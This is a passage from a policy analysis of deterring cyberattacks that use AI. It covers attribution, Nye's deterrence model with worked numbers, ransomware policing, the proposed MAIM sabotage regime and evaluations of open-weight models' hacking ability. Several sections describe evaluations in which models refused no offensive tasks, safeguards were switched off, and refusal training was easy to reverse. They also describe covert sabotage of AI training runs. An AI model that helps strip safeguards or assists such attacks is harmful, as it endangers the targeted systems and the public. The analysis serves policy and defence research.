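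Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention. Russia objected to a provision that lets police access data stored abroad with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, and it campaigned for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. China, Russia and the European Union were among more than 70 signatories at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there.

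The UN cybercrime convention takes effect 90 days after its fortieth ratification, and at the end of 2025 it was still far from that number. It remains open for signature until 31 December 2026. The UN's convention against corruption needed only 30 ratifications and took two years to get them. Once in force, the cybercrime convention could give Germany a formal way to ask Russia for the server's records, but Russia could refuse if it thought helping would harm its sovereignty or security. A government is unlikely to hand over proof that its own spies paid the gang.

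Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology companies have opposed the UN convention. Its powers to share electronic evidence cover any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, not only hacking. A government that jails its critics could therefore ask other countries for those critics' messages. Opponents also say that the convention gives too little protection to security researchers who break into systems in good faith.

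Supporters point out that a state can refuse a request if it has good reason to think it aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But this protection depends on the state that receives the request, and the person concerned may never learn of the request. The danger is particularly serious for AI companies' records, because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and private lives. A request for the account that sent specific attack commands at a specific time would reveal much less than a request for everything a suspect had ever typed.

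### What joint attribution achieves

Governments often announce attributions jointly. On 27 August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, published an account of a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies and other targets. Security companies call the group behind much of this activity Salt Typhoon. The agencies linked the campaign to three Chinese technology companies that they said supplied China's army and Ministry of State Security.

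The announcement made a technical judgement and a political one. It described the intruders' methods, listed indicators of compromise and named companies that served the Chinese state. It did not make the case that China had broken international law, which probably made it easier for 13 countries with different views of the law to sign.

Telecommunications companies benefited most clearly. The intruders had mostly used known flaws that already had patches, so companies could fix them and search their networks for the traces the agencies listed. The involvement of Germany, Japan, Poland and others also made the accusation harder to dismiss as an American one. But the agencies dated the activity back to at least 2021, so by then much of the spying had already happened. China rejected the accusation, and there is no public evidence that the announcement made the group stop.

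More signatories don't necessarily mean more evidence. If one government supplied the crucial intelligence and the other 12 relied on it, all 13 would repeat any error in it. Joint statements would be more convincing if each agency said which findings it had confirmed from its own networks.

### An independent attribution body

Many governments will not accept an accusation by the United States and its allies, however many countries sign it. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, proposed an international consortium of academics, technical experts and companies to investigate major cyberattacks. The consortium would exclude governments to make its findings more credible.

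Such a body would have no spies to intercept orders, which are often the best evidence of who directed an attack. It would have to trust governments to supply secret intelligence, or refuse it and perhaps be unable to make the political judgement about who was responsible. It would also need access to victims' networks and AI companies' records, but a company might hesitate to help implicate a government that could ban its products.

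A voluntary body that investigates cyberattacks shouldn't expect states to accept its verdicts more readily than those of the inspectors who investigated chemical attacks in Syria, who had the authority of a treaty and could study physical samples. In 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons there. In January 2023 investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma, but Syria and Russia rejected the finding. The cyber body's reports could still preserve evidence for later trials.

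A narrower body could check only the technical judgement. With both sides' consent, its experts would compare a victim's records with an AI company's and publish whether they matched. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies found a match on the day they compared their evidence. The METR reviews show that AI companies will sometimes give outsiders access to sensitive records, although METR is examining the models' behaviour rather than judging a dispute between states. To persuade both Beijing and Washington, the experts would have to come from several countries, including some allied with neither. They would have little to compare if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

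## Can attackers who use AI be deterred?

Governments can deter some attackers who use AI, but probably more by making attacks fail than by threatening punishment. Threats work best on governments that have a lot to lose. They work less well on criminals whom nobody can identify and on terrorists who don't fear punishment, and AI could make both groups more dangerous.

### Four ways to discourage an attack

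In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye described four ways to persuade people that they would lose more than they gain by attacking. The most familiar is punishment, such as prison, sanctions or military retaliation. A government can respond to a cyberattack with any of these instead of hacking back. Another is denial, which makes an attack likely to fail or expensive to attempt. Denial includes the ability to recover, because a gang gains little by locking a hospital's records if the hospital can restore them in an hour.

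Entanglement means that a successful attack would also hurt the attacker. If China blacked out American cities, it would damage one of its own largest customers. Norms work through reputation. A government that uses chemical weapons loses standing even with countries it hasn't harmed. Some scholars use the word deterrence only for punishment and denial, but Nye considers this disagreement mostly a matter of wording.

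Denial and entanglement can work even if nobody finds out who the attacker is. Punishment requires identifying the attacker, and norms also depend on this to some extent, because an attack doesn't harm a government's reputation if nobody connects the two.

Nye compares deterring cyberattacks to deterring crime, where a policy can be useful without stopping every offender. That comparison suits ransomware and spying better than catastrophic misuse, because a country can tolerate thousands of minor intrusions a year but may not be able to tolerate even one engineered epidemic.

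### When does an attack pay?

An attacker who weighs gains against losses will attack when:

*p × B > C + q × F*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *B* is what success is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of mounting the attack, *q* is the chance that somebody identifies and punishes the attacker, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 units to a gang and the penalty is 5 units, with a 10% chance of punishment. AI doubles the gang's chance of success and cuts its costs by 80%:

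| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost, *C* | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain from attacking | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| To stop the attack, *q* must rise above | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Or *p* must fall below | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Without AI, the attacker gains only slightly from the attack, and doubling the chance of punishment would remove that gain. With AI, the chance of punishment would have to rise more than sevenfold to remove the gain, to a level that few police forces reach for burglary. Defenders could instead lower *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, but more than four in five of the attacks that now succeed would have to fail. Combining the two is easier. If better defences brought *p* back to 0.2, the chance of punishment, *q*, would need to exceed only 0.36.

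The other two routes also fit the condition. Entanglement lowers *B* because a successful attack would also hurt the attacker, which makes success less valuable. Norms raise *F* because damage to the attacker's reputation adds to the penalty.

The condition leaves out the risk of escalation. Retaliation may provoke a second attack, and an attacker who expects a government to hold back for that reason will take its threat less seriously. Attackers also act on their own estimates of *p* and *q*, which may be wrong. Parts of a large organisation may even disagree with each other. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may judge the same risk quite differently. Some attackers may be irrational, or may have goals that make a penalty irrelevant to them.

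A fixed penalty may not deter a gang that attacks repeatedly. Suppose the gang uses AI to attack 25 targets, and each attack carries an independent 10% risk of identification. The gang has a 93% chance of being identified at least once. But it expects to gain 95 units before any punishment, so a single penalty of 5 units would not deter it even if punishment were certain. Penalties would have to grow with the number of victims, and there is a limit to how long a prison sentence can be. Repetition can also encourage restraint, though, because governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have reason to avoid a quarrel.

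### Which attackers can governments deter?

Nye argues that deterrence depends on who the attacker is and what the attacker wants to do. This table builds on his judgements:

| Attacker | Punishment | Denial | Entanglement | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major states, such as China | Strongest against the worst attacks | Limits damage, but skilled spies get in | Strong | Some effect |
| Isolated states, such as North Korea | Few sanctions left to threaten | Useful | Weak | Weak |
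| Proxies | Has to reach the sponsor | Useful | Through the sponsor | Through the sponsor |
| Criminals | Works if police can reach them | Strong | Some, because they need victims who can pay | Mainly helps police cooperate |
| Terrorists | Weak against those ready to die | The main route | Weak | Weak |

States have the most to lose from launching a catastrophic attack. The United States has said that it may respond to a cyberattack by any necessary means, and many lawyers would treat an attack that killed people or destroyed property as an armed attack. Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Nye quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

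The public record fits this view but doesn't prove it. No state is known to have caused mass casualties through a cyberattack. The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, which many blame on Russia, cut off about 225,000 customers for three to six hours. States may have held back out of fear, or because such attacks are unreliable. Nye points out that planners can't be sure when a cyberattack will work, how long the effects will last or whom it will hurt. If AI makes attacks more predictable, it will remove this second reason for restraint.

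North Korea shows the limits of punishment and entanglement. It trades little with the rest of the world, and the United States has charged its hackers and imposed sanctions on them for years. According to the FBI, they still stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

**Proxies** may be beyond the reach of foreign police, so states have to deter the government that pays or shelters them. That government can sometimes stop them. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil after requests from the United States, which suggests that Russia could have acted earlier. The cooperation ended weeks later when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

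**Criminals** want money, so making attacks riskier or less profitable can deter them, and some avoid targets that would provoke a government to pursue them. After its attack stopped Colonial Pipeline's fuel deliveries in 2021, the gang DarkSide announced that its goal was to make money, not to cause problems for society. Within about a week of the attack, it said it was closing, though researchers soon linked a new gang to it. Nye's example of deterrence is the long prison sentence given to Ross Ulbricht, who ran an online drug market. President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in 2025, so the example may now discourage fewer people.

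**Terrorists** who expect to die won't take *F* into account. In the illustration above, they would attack whenever *p* exceeded *C* divided by *B*, which is 10% without AI and 2% with it. Lohn notes that terrorist hackers have historically had little technical skill, which has been an important protection against serious attacks. Governments therefore have to rely mainly on denial, for instance by making sure that DNA companies check orders and customers. They may still be able to deter financiers and suppliers who help terrorists but hope to survive the attack themselves.

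### Did the 2015 agreement with China work?

For years the United States accused China of hacking American companies and passing their secrets to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with such theft, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and that summer newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use them against China.

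On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, they also promised timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how well this worked. The agreement did not cover spying for political or military purposes.

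Intrusions by Chinese groups did fall. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of operating in China or supporting the Chinese state. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement and the sanctions threat of 2015 can't have started it, though they may have kept it going. The charges against the five officers came at about the right time to have started it, as did Xi's reforms, which brought military hackers under tighter control and discouraged them from using state resources for private profit. FireEye thought that the reforms, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed, and the data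 aren't enough to separate their effects. FireEye also saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, which it suspected was an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

Others doubted how much had changed. A critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* said the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that the hackers might simply have become harder to detect. An American official told Fortune (2016) that the government wasn't yet ready to say China was fully complying. FireEye had found that hackers broke into at least two US companies in 2016, but saw no evidence that they had taken data.

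Evidence from one field suggests that the decline reflected more than attackers' efforts to hide. A Lawfare article reports that it persisted even in genetic testing, which China's five-year plan had made a priority. However, the article relied on an internal study by the writer's colleagues.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the United States charged two hackers with stealing from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China may have seen less benefit in keeping the promise.

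Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, nevertheless credit sustained political pressure with one of the steepest drops in hostile cyber activity. This seems plausible because senior officials repeatedly made a specific demand and China had valuable trade at stake. Similar pressure might persuade Beijing to act against a gang that attacks foreign hospitals, since it would lose less by doing so than by giving up the theft of trade secrets. Such pressure would probably do less to stop Chinese spies from preparing wartime attacks on power grids.

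### Indictments, sanctions and ransomware

Indictments rarely put state hackers in prison, and none of the five Chinese officers has appeared in an American court. But indictments can still limit where suspects travel, and a few suspects end up in court. American prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, in 2014 over the theft of military aircraft designs, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. A criminal who wants to spend stolen money abroad has more to fear from an indictment than an officer who never leaves China.

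Governments have had more success in making ransomware less profitable. In 2022 the FBI secretly got into the computers of a gang called Hive and gave victims the keys to unlock their files, which lowered *B* in the condition above before the FBI had arrested anybody. The FBI estimates that this saved victims about $130 million in ransom by the time police shut the network down in January 2023.

In February 2024 a British-led operation seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the largest ransomware gang. LockBit was back online within a week. But police also published details of the partners who carried out its attacks for a share of the ransom, and by May the number of active partners had fallen from 194 to 69. Many probably left because they no longer trusted LockBit to protect their identities. Others may have joined competing gangs.

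Ransom payments have fallen even though attacks have not. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, less than $900 million in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025. Gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, so the average payment per claimed victim fell by nearly 40%. These numbers are uncertain because gangs exaggerate their successes and Chainalysis often finds more payments later. Better backups may explain more of the fall than the police operations do.

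The condition would predict this combination of more attacks and less money per attack if costs were falling too. A gang that can attack cheaply with AI can profit even if most of its victims refuse to pay. Governments could reduce *B* further by banning ransom payments. Britain announced in July 2025 that it planned to do this for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A ban would work better if several countries adopted it together, since gangs could otherwise move to victims in countries that still allow payment. A ban could also leave a hospital without backups unable to recover its records, so governments should help hospitals prepare before imposing one.

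### Persistent engagement

Some strategists think threats are the wrong approach to hostile states. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that the United States should stop holding back until it is attacked. In their view, rivals in cyberspace are in "constant contact", always probing one another's networks, so there is no peace for threats to preserve. They proposed persistent engagement instead, which means contesting rivals continually, for instance by disrupting their servers before an attack.

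US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, adopted the approach in 2018. It reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company known for online propaganda during that year's congressional elections. Such operations raise *C* and lower *p*, and a government can carry them out without proving anything in public. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* points out that they can therefore support deterrence as well as compete with it.

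The main objection to continual operations is that they could start a larger conflict. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) consider this fear unwarranted. They think rivals can learn from repeated contact what each side will tolerate, and so keep their competition below the level of war.

Healey and Snyder doubt that rivals will learn the same lesson, because each side tends to consider its own operations acceptable and the other's a betrayal. American intelligence agencies concluded that President Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he saw the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks on Russia. Rivals will struggle to agree on limits through hacking alone if a leader regards news reports as attacks.

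Optimists, including The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, point out that the feared escalation hasn't happened so far. But most of this experience comes from periods when the major powers were not close to war. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations may release tension in calmer times but tempt governments to strike early in a severe crisis. Even Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, found "no basis for confidence" that such operations would be harmless in a military crisis.

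The benefits are uncertain too. Healey and Snyder see no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years. There might have been more attacks without the strategy, so this doesn't show that it failed. But its supporters should say what result would persuade them that it wasn't working, because otherwise they could treat every new attack as a reason for more of the same operations.

Allies may also object to operations on their territory. Chatham House reports that a French cyber commander was worried about "relatively aggressive" American operations on European networks, which were meant to counter Russian intrusions.

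AI makes persistent engagement riskier in one respect. If a military unit had struck back within hours of the Hugging Face break-in, before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, it might have hit an American company. AI may also help attackers replace disrupted servers and tools quickly, so that each operation against them does less damage.

### Making AI-assisted attacks fail

AI companies can interrupt an attack by closing the attackers' accounts, but this adds little to *C* if the attackers can open another account in ten minutes. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. When OpenAI introduced checks for some business customers in April 2025, it asked for a government identity document and let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days.

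Attackers can get around such checks with stolen documents or accounts bought from illegal resellers. The checks can also exclude honest researchers whose documents a company doesn't accept. Suppose identity checks in the earlier illustration raised the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 1 and the chance of punishment from 10% to 30%. The expected gain would fall from 3.3 to 1.5, so the attack would still be worthwhile for the attackers. If better defences also halved *p* to 0.2, they would expect to lose 0.5.

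Bans and checks don't work on open-weight models, but they can still help by pushing attackers from the best closed models to weaker open-weight ones. This helps only while open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

Faster patching works whichever model the attackers use. If an attack depends on a single flaw and 85% of the targets have repaired it, *p* falls from 0.4 to 0.06, just low enough to make the attack unprofitable. At the 2025 repair rate of 26%, *p* would fall only to about 0.3.

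Shared warnings help organisations decide which flaw to repair first. They can also deter attacks by shortening the time in which an exploit is useful. Suppose attackers want to hit 200 targets at a steady pace over 11 days, as in the earlier example of the Artex espionage campaign. Each attack brings an expected gain of 3.3 units, but developing the exploit beforehand costs 150 units. Once a warning arrives, the remaining targets protect themselves well enough that attacking them is no longer worthwhile.

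| Warning arrives after | Targets attacked before it | Attackers' expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 510 |
| 114 hours | About 85 | About 130 |
| 52 hours | About 40 | About −18 |

If the attackers expected a warning within 52 hours, they would have no reason to develop the exploit, even if nobody identified them. Nye describes exposing an attacker's code as a form of punishment that doesn't require attribution, since it can make an expensive zero-day worthless.

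AI weakens this protection by making exploits cheaper to develop. If the exploit cost only 20 units, the warning would have to arrive within about eight hours to make the campaign unprofitable. Attackers also won't be deterred unless they know that warnings travel quickly. Governments could publish examples of campaigns that a warning cut short, without revealing how they detected the attackers.

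### When threats expose secret sources

A government that punishes an attacker publicly may have to show how it knows who was responsible. In 2014 hackers damaged computers and leaked data at Sony Pictures, which had made a film mocking North Korea's leader. The US government blamed North Korea but tried not to reveal all its evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. According to Nye, the scepticism diminished after a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks. But the leak also gave North Korea a reason to search its networks for those spies.

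Such access can be worth more than the punishment it makes possible, because it may provide warning of the next attack. Nye distinguishes three audiences that need different amounts of proof. The victim's government needs high confidence before it retaliates, but it can rely on secret intelligence. The public and other countries may want to see evidence. The attackers know what they did, so they only have to believe that the victim's government knows it too.

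This makes private threats useful. A government can tell the attackers' sponsor in general terms what it knows, and what it will do if the attacks continue, without revealing its source. Private threats do less to discourage other attackers, who never hear of them, and they can't win public support for sanctions. It is also hard to tell whether they work. Russian hacking seemed to slow after the United States warned Russia shortly before the 2016 election, and Obama's officials called the warning a success. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

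When a government wants to publicly accuse someone of an attack, it can sometimes use evidence from security and AI companies instead of secret intelligence. The companies may still want to withhold their detection methods, but revealing those methods would not expose a government's spies.

### A declared strategy for attacks on AI systems

*AI Security Priorities* ranks a national deterrence strategy first among its ten most important proposals, but does not include it among its ten most cost-effective. The strategy is meant to deter attacks on American AI systems, such as model theft or data centre sabotage, rather than attacks carried out with AI. It also differs from threatening other countries to stop them from building AI.

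Protecting models from theft would still help prevent misuse. A thief who copies a closed model can run it without the company's monitoring, remove its safeguards and avoid account bans. The proposal argues that a foreign government may see stealing an American model as an acceptable risk because the United States hasn't said how it would respond.

The strategy would have two parts. Officials would use a detailed and mostly secret document to match responses, such as sanctions, to different kinds of attack. In a shorter public statement, they would tell other governments that attacks on American AI would have serious consequences, but would leave the exact response open. Before officials write either part, researchers would examine which responses existing law allows and how particular rivals might react.

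A vague public statement would let the government respond in proportion, but rivals might not believe it. A precise one would be more credible, but it could force the government to act on weak evidence, or suggest to rivals that they could safely do anything below the stated limit. According to the proposal, a public statement could also advertise how valuable and vulnerable American AI systems are.

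Attribution would be a problem here too. According to the proposal, the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove publicly. Its strategy would therefore have to explain how the government would act when a rival denied responsibility. A threat to respond would also be hard to believe if carrying it out regularly exposed the sources that detect such thefts.

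If governments make a similar declaration about attacks carried out with AI, they should tie it to the harm rather than the tool. Victims often can't tell whether attackers used a model, and an attack that shuts down hospitals puts patients in the same danger either way. If governments promised to respond to any deliberate attack of that kind, they wouldn't have to establish whether AI was used. The promise would also cover attackers who used an open-weight model.

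## Can states be deterred from building or releasing models that others could misuse?

Most attackers use AI models that a company has built and either runs for its customers or has published for anyone to download. Governments could therefore put pressure on the suppliers of models as well as on attackers. Suppliers are easier to find than attackers and have more to lose. But they earn money from their models and mostly intend no harm, so it is harder to make a threat that is both credible and proportionate.

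### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring states from building dangerous AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance, because the rival could then dictate terms to everyone else, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. MAIM relies more on denial than on punishment, because a racing state mainly stands to lose the project itself.

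The sabotage could start with spying and move on to secret interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. States could then openly attack data centres or their power plants by computer, and in the last resort with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues set out several conditions for this threat to keep the peace:

- **Visible red lines.** States have to know which projects would provoke sabotage. The clearest candidate in the paper is AI that does AI research without people, with each generation designing the next. Ordinary AI services should be safe from attack.
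- **Detection.** Rivals have to notice such a project in time, through spying or agreed inspections.
- **Ability to sabotage.** Data centres have to stay vulnerable. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The paper suggests that states agree not to fortify them, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences.
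- **Controlled escalation.** States should explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles.

The threat depends on all of these conditions holding together. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of detecting a project in time, an 80% chance of deciding to act, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it acts. The project still has a 49% chance of surviving. If a second rival has the same chances, independent of the first, that falls to 24%. A government that hopes to dominate the world might accept the odds in either case.

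Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Training runs often go wrong on their own, and the paper notes that this gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug won't be deterred, and one who wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a state that did nothing.

### Objections to MAIM

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such a standoff would be stable. It would require states to see each other's projects clearly and be able to disrupt them. Both are probably easy while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's computers and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden model. This might still work if training became less centralised, though they call the idea speculative.

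Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a sabotage regime as high and the risk of misuse as low. They prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI, for which they rate both risks as low. These ratings are their own judgements, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues object that states would break such a treaty unless somebody could verify it and threaten force. Both sides, however, want better verification, and neither thinks mutual threats of sabotage should last for ever.

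In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are also concerned about war. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A government that believes AGI will let a rival dominate it has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival can't credibly promise restraint. The paper favours cooperation, "perhaps" with carefully designed deterrence.

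Its description of the case for racing shows how a threat of sabotage could help deter it. A state gets 4 units if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and nothing if only its rival races. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If sabotage left a lone racer with nothing, a chance of sabotage above 25% would make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. But that threshold is only illustrative, because the numbers only rank the outcomes, and the calculation leaves out any war the sabotage might start.

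Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the danger of preventive attack exists whether or not anybody endorses such attacks, so states should make that danger more predictable. Their historical examples only partly support this. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, and both countries kept their weapons. The paper's other example, the Stuxnet malware, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but only delayed Iran's programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. Rivals who shared that doubt would have less reason to risk a war.

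### Why sabotage does little against misuse

MAIM is mainly meant to stop one state from dominating the others. A model can help criminals break into hospital computer systems long before it could give a government the power to dominate others. Destroying a data centre also doesn't stop a terrorist from using a model they have already downloaded. Some forms of sabotage could themselves resemble catastrophic misuse, since a cyberattack on a data centre's power plant might also cut off power to nearby homes and hospitals.

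Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose separate measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states:

| What states would control | Proposed measures | Main weakness against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | License and track advanced chips, and have them report their location | Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training one, and attackers can rent them |
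| Weights, a model's trained parameters | Guard them against thieves and insiders, and ban publication of models with an expert virologist's skills | Nobody can recall weights that are already public |
| Access to models | Train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers and check customers | Users can remove or avoid most of these safeguards on an open-weight model |

These measures require the United States and China to agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, but they don't require anyone to threaten a rival's data centres. Agreeing to this is harder for China because its companies publish many of their best models.

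### Secure against thieves but open to rivals

MAIM and non-proliferation place conflicting demands on security. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need to be secure enough to keep their models from non-state actors, but vulnerable enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept this compromise. They would protect models against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable states. Keeping out those states could take years, and companies would have to remove many of their researchers because, they say, more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens. They also argue that publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower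 to use it.

AI makes that middle level of security harder to maintain. According to the paper, a single zero-day in an iPhone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. When only a few governments could find such flaws, a company could be open to spies and still fairly safe from criminals. Now that models can find flaws too, criminals may use them to discover the same ones. A spy who can sabotage a model may also be able to copy it, and thieves can then steal from spy agencies, as they did before the WannaCry attack.

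Agreed inspections are a better way to monitor a rival than deliberately weak security, because a company can admit inspectors without making itself easier to steal from. But inspectors may learn more than they need to, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. If an AI system did the inspecting, both governments would have to be sure that neither had tampered with it.

### How far behind are Chinese open-weight models?

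If a developer publishes a model, others can misuse it without having to steal it. In hacking, leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best restricted American ones by about four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this gap in July 2026 by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap from an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* tested a newer model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot.

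| Source | Chinese open-weight model | Performs like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

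The gap looks wider in test scores. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI, the US government centre that published the assessment, had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

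Both ways of measuring can be right, because models are improving quickly. If the length of hacking tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model five months behind can manage tasks only about half as long. That is a large difference in skill, but defenders have only five months to prepare.

The December result matters most for governments that want to restrict models. On 12 June the United States barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks. The tests covered only hacking, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to trick or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*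 (Martin, 2026). Running a model this large takes several high-end chips, which an attacker can rent.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its new Kimi model less useful to hackers by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduced hacking ability when it introduced the model in October.

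Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They did even less to limit an attacker who could choose between models, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the released Kimi model. The best score available from the two companies fell only from 90.5% to 85.7%. The cuts would have had more effect if DeepSeek had made similar ones.

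Removing attack material probably does so little because much of a model's hacking skill comes from its general ability to understand code. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws emerged from better reasoning about code and greater independence. Anthropic didn't train it specifically for that task. Moonshot wanted a strong programming model, and by its own figures K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test of coding agents.

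Removing material from the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. AISI warns that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, whereas they would have to teach the model anything it never learned. Removal may work better in biology, where a developer could leave out advanced virology without making the model worse at programming. Safeguards are needed, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

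### Will China restrict its best models?

The Chinese government has discussed restricting access to China's top AI models, but mostly to protect its own technology. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. According to unnamed sources, they discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including some open ones, and treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. The limits might apply only to future models, or never take effect. The officials were also worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

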